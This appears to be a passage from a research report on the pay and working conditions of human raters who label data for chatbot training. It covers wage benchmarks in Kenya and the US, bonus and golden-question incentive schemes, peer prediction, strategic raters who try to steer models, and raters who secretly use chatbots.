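Unpaid training and tests reduce a rater's effective hourly pay most when a project is short. Suppose a rater spends five unpaid hours qualifying for work at $20 an hour. She makes $16.67 an hour overall if the project gives her 25 paid hours, but only $10 if the client cancels after five. In the American survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. Among contractors, 56% said their training was unpaid.

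Vendors can also refuse to pay for time raters spend on a task. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Taking ten minutes would halve the worker's effective hourly rate. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and received nothing if the attempts failed, even though a model that is hard to break is good news for the developer.

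Rates can drop at short notice too. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that on 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors that a project called Musen was ending. Mercor ran Musen for Meta, and the project had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor then offered contractors a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. It promised steadier work and a higher cap on hours, so some contractors may have ended up with more money, but they would have needed to work 31% more hours to earn the same as before.

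A worker who loses an account can lose a month's income, although their effective hourly pay doesn't fall because they work no hours. About 31% of the American respondents had been suspended, nearly always without pay. Outlier suspended one worker for three months, apparently because of an automated flag, until a manager intervened. Another worker described a man who lost access to nearly $1,000 he had earned and recovered it two years later.

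### Why the rates differ

Two large gaps make up the full range of pay. On a 45-hour week, the average woman in the Kenyan survey earned about 87 cents an hour. The median American in the union's survey earned 17 times as much, and the top rate for lawyers is about 27 times that American median. The other jobs open to workers explain much of the first gap, and scarce expertise explains much of the second.

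**Local alternatives.** A vendor only has to offer slightly more than a person could get elsewhere. Average pay in Kenya's formal sector is $5,032 a year, or about $419 a month, according to ACCIÓ, the Catalan government's trade agency. This is twice what the men in the survey earned. Most labellers would presumably take an average formal job if they could get one, so their alternatives must be worse. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, says employers have little reason to pay more because so many others are ready to replace anyone who leaves.

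Job alternatives also differ between people in the same country. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and some interviewees said that illness or caring for a child ruled out work away from home. This helps explain why graduates in a rich country accept $14 or $15 an hour.

**Scarce expertise.** The supply of people who can do a task is a better explanation than location for why one American gets $15 an hour and another $400. It can also account for changes over time. A Kenyan who joined Remotasks in 2020 said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that he made $10 to $20 an hour at first, but the pay fell as more people signed up. This is one man's account, but he stayed in the same country and on the same platform while his pay fell.

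Raters are paid more for a qualification only if the task requires it. One American respondent with a PhD was recruited as a biology expert, but she then did the same work as people without advanced degrees. Most of the Kenyan respondents were also graduates.

Differences in expertise don't fully explain differences in pay. Among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at the vendor Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so some of that 12.5-fold gap must reflect different jobs. But even in the typical category, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst. Gaps that large would be hard to sustain if raters could easily see and take the best offer. Unpaid entry tests make switching harder, and non-disclosure agreements prevent raters from describing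 their experience to the next employer.

**Vendors' margins.** The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut. Mercor kept roughly 30% of the $500 a week that its first client paid for a software developer, according to Contrary Research. Removing cuts of this size would raise pay by about half, which would matter a great deal to workers, but such cuts explain little of a 17-fold gap.

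OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the Kenyan labellers' work, and the labellers received much less than that. Even if Sama had passed on the whole fee, they would have earned less than the median American rater received in wages in 2025.

**Buyers' market power.** A handful of technology companies buy from many vendors, and competition between those vendors puts pressure on raters. SOMO, a Dutch research group, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down because the company had not yet won the project.

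But market power can't be the main reason for the whole spread, since many of the same developers pay for lawyers at $400 an hour. It seems to matter most where raters are easy to replace. Mercor's pay cut from $21 to $16 fits this explanation, although a fall in demand for the work could also have caused it.

**Moving work between countries.** If developers could send any task to any country, pay for the same task would converge. General labelling shows some sign of this. The micro1 listing offered $6 to $10 an hour in most countries, which is far above average Kenyan earnings and well below the American median. The Decoder describes Chinese companies running teams of Kenyan video labellers through WhatsApp groups, so a buyer hardly needs an office to hire workers in a new country.

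Most of the market is less mobile. Only 18% of the roles on AITraining.jobs were open worldwide in December 2026. An American civil rights lawyer has no close substitute in Nairobi, and a developer may need raters who know a particular language or country. The possibility of moving work abroad therefore weakens generalists' bargaining position and can keep their pay down even when no work moves. It has much less effect on specialists.

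### Four benchmarks for fair pay

The market rate is what other employers pay for similar work. The legal minimum is the lowest wage the law allows where the worker lives, though the law may not cover that kind of worker. A living wage pays for a decent standard of living there, including food, housing, healthcare, education and something for emergencies. The fourth benchmark is the minimum wage in the buyer's country, which for most large developers is the United States.

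The Kenyan worker in this comparison is a woman in Nairobi who earns the survey's average of KSh 21,850 a month and is assumed to work 45 hours a week. The American worker is Kirn Gill II, who rated Google search results for Telus in Missouri for $14 an hour in 2025.

| Benchmark | Kenyan labeller | Missouri rater |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate | Below the median for data entry, about KSh 39,000 | $1 below the survey median of $15 |
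| Legal minimum | Above the minimum for a copy-typist, below that for a clerk | 25 cents above the state minimum of $13.75 |
| Living wage | About 54% of an estimate for smaller Kenyan towns | Probably below |
| Minimum in the buyer's country | About 12% of the US federal minimum | Almost twice the federal minimum of $7.25 |

The market rate depends on which jobs count as similar. Payscale's *Average Data Entry Specialist Hourly Pay in Kenya* (2026) gives a median of KSh 200 an hour, but the middle half of its range runs from KSh 103 to 450. The Kenyan labeller's rate of about KSh 112 falls just inside it. Gill's pay would look far worse against the median advert of $50 an hour than against the survey's $15, though most of those adverts seek skills that his job didn't require. Matching the market rate can also make a vendor look fair if buyers' power is holding down pay across the industry.

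Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation but has no category for data labellers. In April 2026 the Nairobi minimum was KSh 21,749 a month for a copy-typist and KSh 24,818 for a clerk, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026). The labeller's pay is therefore either KSh 101 above the minimum or about KSh 3,000 below it, depending on which category is used. In May the government raised the lowest rate by 12%, to KSh 18,047, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026). If the copy-typist's rate rose by the same proportion, the labeller's pay is now below both minimums. WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, but noted that no minimum wage covers their work.

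A living wage is a much harder standard to meet. GLWC's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025), from a coalition that estimates living costs, puts it at KSh 40,655 a month. The estimate is for a family of five with 1.69 earners in a smaller town, and living in Nairobi probably costs more. WageIndicator's version, the Living Tariff, adds costs that self-employed people must cover themselves, such as internet access and insurance. None of the women WageIndicator surveyed earned that much, and only about two in ten men did.

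At $14 an hour, Gill would earn $29,120 before tax for a year of full-time work. A Telus rater on the same wage in Richmond, Virginia, said it didn't cover necessities. It is less certain whether the wage would cover Gill's, because costs differ between the two places and a living wage depends heavily on household size.

Of these benchmarks, the minimum wage where the buyer is based is the hardest for the Kenyan labeller's pay to meet and the easiest for Gill's. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, she would earn about $1,414 a month, more than three times Kenya's average formal wage. OpenAI's fee to Sama would have covered that and left $5.25 an hour for everything else. Gill's pay is well above the federal minimum but below the 2025 minimum of $16.50 in California, where Google is based.

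Missouri's minimum wage was due to rise to $15 at the end of 2025, and Gill expected Telus to let him go instead of paying it. Even before the increase, 32 minutes of unpaid work a week would have brought effective pay down to the existing minimum of $13.75 for a rater with 29 paid hours at $14.

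## How can a developer pay for careful judgment that it cannot observe?

A rater paid $14 an hour earns the same whether she studies both answers or picks one at a glance, and a rater paid by the task earns more by glancing. Most employers could see the difference in the finished work, but a developer can tell little about a rater's effort from a preference label, because careful people disagree too. Economists call this moral hazard, in which the worker decides how much effort to make and the employer bears the consequences of poor work without seeing that decision.

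### Carelessness or disagreement?

Liu and colleagues reduce the problem to one number, η (the Greek letter eta), which is the share of comparisons that a rater judges carefully. On the others she flips a coin. If p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, then:

P(label A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

A developer can't always tell how careful a rater is from how often she sides with the majority. A rater who is always careful picks A 70% of the time on questions where 70% of careful people prefer A. A rater who is careful only half the time and otherwise guesses at random also picks A 70% of the time on questions where 90% of careful people prefer it, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

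The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters in 2022 is just as ambiguous. Suppose the researchers were always careful and their opinions varied as much as the raters' did. The model then gives 63% if the raters were always careful and the questions split people roughly 75 to 25. It also gives 63% if the raters were careful only about 41% of the time and the questions split people 90 to 10.

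Raters who chose at random would do limited damage. Their labels would pull every preference probability towards 50% but never past it, so with enough labels, the answer that most careful people prefer would still be chosen more often. Real shortcuts are probably worse because they repeat the same error. If a hurried rater always picks the longer answer, the reward model will learn to favour length.

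### A bonus that makes care worthwhile

The standard economic tool here is the principal–agent model. The developer (the principal) offers a contract, and the rater (the agent) reads it and then chooses η. The developer wants good data for as little money as possible, subject to two constraints:

- **Participation constraint:** the rater's expected pay, minus what the effort costs her, must be at least as good as her best alternative.
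- **Incentive constraint:** the level of care the developer wants must also be the level that suits the rater best under the contract.

Suppose the developer mixes 20 golden questions into a batch and pays a bonus for at least 16 matches with the expected answers. A careful rater gives the expected answer to each with probability p = 0.9. She would need $10 to make up for the time and concentration that full care takes, and $5 for half care.

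| Rater's care | Cost of effort | Chance of matching one question | Chance of winning the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | $10 | 90% | 95.7% |
| Careful half the time | $5 | 70% | 23.8% |
| Never careful | $0 | 50% | 0.6% |

Let B be the bonus. The rater does at least as well with full care as with no care if 0.957B − 10 is at least 0.006B, so B must be at least 10/0.951, or $10.52. She does at least as well with full care as with half care if 0.957B − 10 is at least 0.238B − 5, which requires only about $6.95. This second threshold is lower because half care saves her half the effort but reduces her chance of the bonus by three-quarters. The smallest bonus that satisfies both conditions is therefore $10.52.

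The participation constraint sets the base pay. If the rater could earn $15 in the same time doing undemanding work, she needs a base of about $14.94. Her expected pay is then $25, which equals the $15 she gives up plus $10 for her effort. So the bonus costs the developer nothing extra on average, as long as the rater doesn't mind the risk of missing it.

Real raters have more than three options. If 95% care costs a rater $9.50, she still wins the bonus 92% of the time at that level. With a bonus of $10.52, she is about eight cents better off than with full care. Near full care, each extra percentage point of care costs her ten cents and raises her chance of winning by only 0.64 points, so the bonus would have to be about $15.70 to make full care worthwhile. The developer could lower the base pay to compensate, but more of the rater's income would then depend on the test.

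Even a perfectly careful rater fails this test 4.3% of the time. Over ten batches, her chance of failing at least once is 36%. That may be acceptable if she loses only a bonus, but not if the vendor suspends raters who fail.

### Why golden questions must be near-certain

If careful people instead split 60 to 40 on the questions and everything else stays the same, a fully careful rater reaches 16 matches only 5.1% of the time, a half-careful one 1.9% and a careless one 0.6%. The bonus needed to make full care worthwhile rises to about $222, and a fully careful rater still misses it about 19 times out of 20.

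Lowering the pass mark to 12 matches out of 20 helps somewhat, reducing the bonus needed to about $29. But careful raters still fail 40% of the time, and careless raters now pass 25% of the time, because the questions provide little information about who was paying attention.

In a follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set out two rules for choosing golden questions. The answers should be near-certain, and the questions should look like ordinary work, because a rater who can spot them can save her effort for them. The researchers suggest using a few dozen, perhaps up to a hundred, partly because raters can more easily defeat a small set by sharing the ones they have seen.

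To find such questions, they use a reward model to pick out the comparisons it is most certain about, and suggest that human experts then check the selection. They tested one reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, it matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. This method is somewhat circular, because a reward model's certainty comes from earlier labels. If the earlier raters shared a blind spot, a new rater who doesn't have it could lose her bonus for answering correctly.

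A harder problem is that near-certain questions also tend to be easy. The coin-flip model assumes that an inattentive rater does equally badly on every question, but a hurried person usually gets the obvious ones right. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version that allows for this, in which less care shrinks the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. On a question that careful raters get right 99.99% of the time, a rater whose lack of care halves that difference would still be right 99% of the time. She would pass almost every test built from such questions but do much worse on close calls. So golden questions are good at catching people who don't read at all, but less reliable at catching people who read too fast.

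### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs of chatbot replies, mostly to requests for help with something harmful or illegal. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus worth half as much. The task description included these payment terms.

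Half the group saw two golden questions that looked ordinary and whose answers were more than 99.99% certain according to a reward model. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select, as surveys often do. The researchers then compared the two halves' accuracy on the other seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
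|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking questions separated the better raters from the worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts. But each of the seven questions is worth 14 points, so even the larger gap is less than one question per person. With 45 people in each half, the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The instructed version also had a flaw. In the example the paper reproduces, the added line is an instruction to choose a reply that explains how to humiliate an ex-partner online, so someone who judged safety carefully but overlooked that line would have failed.

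The researchers suggest that the ordinary-looking questions had a stronger influence on people's behavior. Their study can't show this because it offered everyone the same bonus. It does provide evidence that golden questions can help find careless raters, but it didn't test whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Checking against an expert, or against herself

Golden questions are a poor test of how carefully raters judge the close calls that make up much of preference work. A developer could have an expert relabel a sample of each rater's comparisons, but a rater who disagrees with the expert may simply have a different opinion. On questions that split people 60 to 40, two careful people agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if one of them answers at random.

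Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a developer would need to have relabelled to tell a careful rater from a less careful one, using reward models to stand in for the spread of human opinion. For three of four datasets, the developer would need between 100 and 500 per rater. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear-cut. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer assesses her weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them each week. With that much checking, the developer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check the expert's work.

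Their alternative is to show a rater some comparisons twice and see whether she gives the same answer. A careful rater occasionally changes her mind, which the model represents with a small number δ. The chance that her two answers match is:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.02, an always-careful rater repeats her answer 99% of the time, a half-careful one about 75% and a careless one 50%. The formula doesn't include p, the popularity of her opinion, so a rater with unusual but settled views passes this check, though she could fail a comparison with an expert.

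Raters can answer repeated comparisons consistently without taking care. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be consistent, as will someone who always picks the first, unless the developer swaps the order the second time. Some raters will remember what they chose. The method depends on careless raters answering at random, and a bonus for consistency gives them a reason to stop. It seems safer to combine repeated comparisons for close calls with golden questions in which the longer or first answer is clearly wrong.

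### One large bonus or many small ones

A developer could pay for each match instead of offering the all-or-nothing bonus in the example. With 20 golden questions and p = 0.9, a careless rater expects 10 matches and a fully careful one expects 18. At $1.25 a match, the eight extra matches are worth $10, just enough to cover the effort. A base of $2.50 keeps the careful rater's expected pay at $25.

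The two schemes cost the same on average, but a careful rater with bad luck can lose more under the all-or-nothing scheme. If she gets only 15 matches, she earns $3.75 less than she expected under the first scheme but loses the whole $15.70 under the all-or-nothing one. Her pay typically varies by about $1.70 (one standard deviation) under the first scheme and $3.20 under the second.

This matters because most people dislike uncertain pay, especially people with little to fall back on, such as the raters who rely on public assistance. They want compensation for risk, which leaves the developer worse off than if it could observe η directly. Liu and colleagues worked out how this shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows:

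- With a single bonus, it is of order 1/√(n log n).
- With pay for each match, it is of order 1/n, and no other contract shrinks it at a faster rate.

Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the first to about 42% of its size and the second to a quarter. These rates apply for large n and leave out constants that depend on the rater and the work, so a developer can't use them to work out how much money is at stake with 20 questions.

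The single bonus improves slowly as the test grows longer because the rater adjusts her care. If her care stayed fixed, her chance of failing would fall exponentially with the length of the test. But a longer test is more predictable, so she can reduce her care towards the pass mark with little risk of failing, as in the example with 95% care. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, the single bonus would do much better.

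If a rater is indifferent to risk and the developer can set payments freely, paying for each match eliminates the shortfall under either theory of effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that the single bonus gives the developer clearer control over the standard of work, because it sets a pass mark. The single bonus is also easy to explain.

### Paying raters to agree with one another

When there is no answer key, a developer can compare raters with each other. The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever their answers match. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that this encourages raters to over-report the most common answer.

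Paying raters for agreement can work very badly in safety labelling. Suppose 5% of passages are harmful and a careful rater classifies any passage correctly 90% of the time. Two careful raters agree on 82% of passages, but a rater who marks everything "harmless" agrees with a careful colleague on 86%. She therefore earns more without reading anything, and the filter loses the "harmful" labels it needs most.

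Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to fix this. One of them, correlated agreement, pays a rater for matching a colleague's answer on the same item and deducts for matching that colleague's answer on a different item. The rater who always says "harmless" matches 86% of the time in both cases, so she scores zero. Honest raters match 82% of the time on the same item and about 76% on different ones, so they score about six points. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a similar rule for the comparisons used in RLHF. It assumes that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then A beats C by at least as wide a margin as in either of those comparisons.

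Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the group gives an answer that people expected from only a quarter, so everyone who gave it scores well. They would score badly if people had expected three-quarters to give it. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who hold a view then expect it to be more common than other people do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate it, and an honest answer has the highest expected score.

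These schemes are meant to make honesty pay best on average, provided everyone else is honest. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), Prelec's theorem also requires, among other things, a large group whose members start with the same beliefs. For peer prediction, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use and proposes a large, diverse pool of participants as the remedy. A typical labelling project would struggle to assemble either kind of group. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, so there was no second rater's answer to check against.

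Raters can also coordinate on something other than the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, describes a 2014 experiment on MTurk in which people played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better, and told the truth less often than people on a flat rate. The game made cheating unusually easy, and honest answers took no effort, so a flat rate would probably do worse in real labelling. But real raters can easily coordinate without communicating, because they will agree closely if they all judge answers by length.

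Peer prediction can also fail when it is combined with an all-or-nothing bonus. It is designed to give honest raters the highest average score, but Zhang and colleagues show that this doesn't ensure honesty when a rater cares only about reaching a cutoff. She may prefer a strategy with a worse average and a better chance of a very high score. Letting the score set her chance of winning the bonus restores the incentive to be honest, but it adds noise and makes it harder to reward good work accurately. They found better versions, the best of which works fully only for questions with two possible answers.

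Much of the evidence that truth serums work comes from studies that told people honesty would maximise their reward but did not explain the scoring. That announcement alone can have a large effect. In one experiment the review describes, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who really had to donate gave 44%. A third group, told that honest answers paid best, said 47%. A vendor could easily make the same announcement, but it might not be true, since the reward for honesty depends on what everyone else does, and raters who talk to each other would eventually notice if it were false.

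A developer that has some trusted judgments may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares peer prediction with occasional spot checks against a trusted evaluator. It shows theoretically that, when careful evaluation takes effort, spot checks give stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and need fewer trusted evaluations. A developer that can find or make reliable golden questions therefore has good reason to start with spot checks.

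### Raters who want to steer the model

The raters considered so far want money and easy work. A different kind of rater cares what the finished chatbot says and labels carefully in order to change it. Golden questions would do little to stop her, because she can answer them all correctly and label dishonestly only on the topics she cares about.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a chatbot she likes better, on average, by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. The RLHF methods it examines are not strategyproof.

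An example based on one of theirs shows why. A developer wants to choose whichever of two chatbots has the higher average value to its two raters. Ann values only brevity, and Ben values only warmth. Chatbot X scores 0.5 on both qualities. Chatbot Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| | Ann's value | Ben's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
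| X, if Ann pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Y, if Ann pretends to dislike warmth | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If Ann and Ben both label honestly, the developer picks X. If Ann labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she liked brevity, the developer picks Y. Ann gains, Ben gets nothing, and the true average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad result.

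Complete protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce a chatbot's value to the raters. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the value they would get from the best chatbot, or 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof treats training as an election and applies a theorem about voting. To rule out all strategic voting, a method must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both can produce terrible results for the group as a whole. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss in an ordinary project may be smaller.

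Their own proposal accepts a little manipulation in return for better results. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality, with a cautious allowance for error. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4 and the median is 3. Changing the 10 to 100 raises the average to 22 but leaves the median at 3. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of labels she supplies. The method needs enough labels from each rater to estimate her preferences, and it assumes that those preferences are a simple weighted sum of known qualities. The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, even when it is sincere.

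Later work makes ordinary RLHF look less fragile. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between lying about which answer is better and lying about how strongly one prefers it. If raters can misreport only the direction of a preference, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. Raters can still manipulate the result by exaggerating the strength of a preference, which they do by choosing the same side every time on comparisons they find close. This effect is small when raters have clear preferences on all the questions that matter.

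For most paid raters, haste and fatigue are much more plausible problems than politics. Many don't know whose model they are training, and those who hope to keep the job have good reason to give the answers the developer expects. The model in Kleine Buening and colleagues leaves out pay and assumes that raters care about the final chatbot. That fits people in a public consultation, or users clicking approval buttons, better than someone working through a queue at $15 an hour.

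One worrying exception is that some professionals are now training models to do their own jobs, which gives them a motive to teach badly. Another is that an organised group could place several people on the same project. Because a few people supplied so much of the data for Anthropic's 2022 models and for WebGPT, one determined person among them could have had a real effect. Limiting each rater's share of the data would reduce that danger without a new training method, but the developer would also have to rely less on the raters it trusts most.

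## Do raters' identity and working conditions change the model?

Raters' pay, working conditions and backgrounds can all affect the labels they produce. How much those effects change the finished model is much less certain, because researchers can rarely train a separate model on each group's labels and compare the results. Most of the evidence therefore covers only the labels, and much of it comes from tasks simpler than judging a chatbot's answers.

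### Pay and the quality of work

Several early studies found that higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. In two MTurk experiments that Mason and Watts reported in 2009, better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. These workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't motivate them any further. A quota system, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

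Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that extra pay can improve quality too. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article. Some workers got nothing more, some got an extra $1 whatever they did, and some got the $1 only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found. Both bonuses led workers to find about 1.3 more errors on average. Because many workers missed the conditional bonus, average pay was 97 cents, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one, so each additional error cost about 36 cents instead of 77.

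The researchers think the extra dollar improved work, even though it was offered unconditionally, because buyers on MTurk can reject poor work and pay nothing. A worker who fears rejection has more to lose when the job pays $1.50 than when it pays 50 cents. To check this explanation, the researchers told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee their pay. Those workers found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer errors than workers on the same flat rate without the guarantee.

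The team then tried a $1 bonus for good work on three other tasks.

| Task | People | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 errors a minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of pictures | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 answers a minute | More correct answers than under any flat rate |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | Little or none; accuracy was already 95.2% |
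| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | None; accuracy was 75.4% without it |

Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only when more effort produces better work. The bonus must also be large enough to notice, since five cents did almost nothing. This fits the theory that a bonus has to make the extra effort worthwhile. Effort probably helps with only part of preference comparison. A rater who tries harder can check a claim or read a long answer to the end, but she won't get better at judging which of two good jokes is funnier.

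Other results are mixed. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reported that the size of a bonus alone did not affect effort or quality, but changing the size between tasks did. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that experiment was already four times the base pay, and that every worker was offered one. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* reported that higher pay could reduce accuracy in an experiment on labelling tweets about disasters.

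In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) compared the effects of a bonus and clearer instructions. They showed 307 people on Prolific 100 pictures of building entrances and asked whether each entrance was accessible to wheelchair users. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 by getting at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers right. Those offered the bonus were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the rest, and took 27% longer over each picture. Detailed rules made a much bigger difference. People who had them were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for people who had only a general definition of accessibility.

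The experiment's design caused part of that second gap. One of the researchers had set the correct answers by following the detailed rules, which require, for example, a handrail on every ramp. People without the rules therefore lost marks for not applying a standard they hadn't seen. The experiment is good evidence that clear rules make raters agree more with the people who wrote them, but weaker evidence that rules improve raters' judgment.

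### Time limits and missing expertise

American raters told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about time pressure and inadequate training, but it is hard to say how much either harms the labels. In the spelling task, people who worked three minutes longer found about 1.3 more errors, as many as the bonus added. They may simply have been more careful, so shortening a time limit by three minutes might not do equal damage. Still, the bonus in the wheelchair study made people slow down, so a vendor that pays for accuracy probably weakens the effect of that pay if it also enforces a tight time limit.

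Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels but measure neither. In the speech task, workers got about three-quarters of the words right and the bonus didn't help them with the rest, which suggests that money may not make up for missing skill.

A rater's claim to expertise is not a reliable guide to accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers for inattention or poor quality but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

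*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 Americans to repeat labelling tasks from published studies. The participants' agreement with human coders was consistently low, even on tasks where the coders usually agreed with one another, so difficult questions don't fully explain the disagreement.

### Raters who secretly use chatbots

Some raters use AI to do the work that is meant to train it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said vendors had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three had used it and shared an apparent termination letter. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it bans chatbots and immediately removes anyone it catches using one. Neither the contractors nor Mercor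 said what share of raters use AI.

The available measurements come from research surveys, and they vary widely:

- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported that up to 45% of submissions in the researchers' own laboratory were evidently chatbot-assisted. One respondent wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".
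- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study by Prolific found very little sign of AI agents on most platforms, though it flagged 16% of responses on MTurk. The study looked for software that completes a survey by itself, not for people pasting in a chatbot's answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

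None of these figures measures how often raters use a chatbot to choose between two answers. A choice leaves no prose to inspect and hardly any keystrokes. Accuracy checks might not catch this either, since the people the keystroke study caught outperformed honest participants, and a chatbot should be able to answer an easy golden question.

If raters use another chatbot to label answers and nobody detects it, the reward model could learn that chatbot's preferences. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but a popular chatbot always picks the more polished one. If 9% of the labels come from that chatbot, the polished answer wins 0.91 × 50% + 9% = 54.5% of the time. The developer would mistake this for a slight human preference.

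Cox also spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, or chose at random, and wondered whether it mattered. It probably makes little difference unless that person supplies a lot of the data. If 1% of labels are deliberately reversed on a question where 90% of people prefer the same answer, the measured preference falls only to 89.2%.

### Strain that many raters share

Poor conditions might bias raters as well as make them careless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain could push raters' preferences in one direction. People who have spent weeks under pressure or reading about abuse might come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately, validate everything and put off practical advice. A reward model trained on their choices would then give such answers higher scores.

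Imagine two replies to a grieving user, one comforting and one practical. Raters who are not under strain choose each half the time. Strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, and 20% of the labels come from raters under strain. The comforting reply's overall share is then:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 65% = 53%

The errors here all point the same way, so averaging would not bring the result back towards 50%, as it would if strain only made raters err at random. With 10,000 independent labels, the developer would measure the distorted figure of 53% to within about one percentage point, and more labels would only make that measurement more precise.

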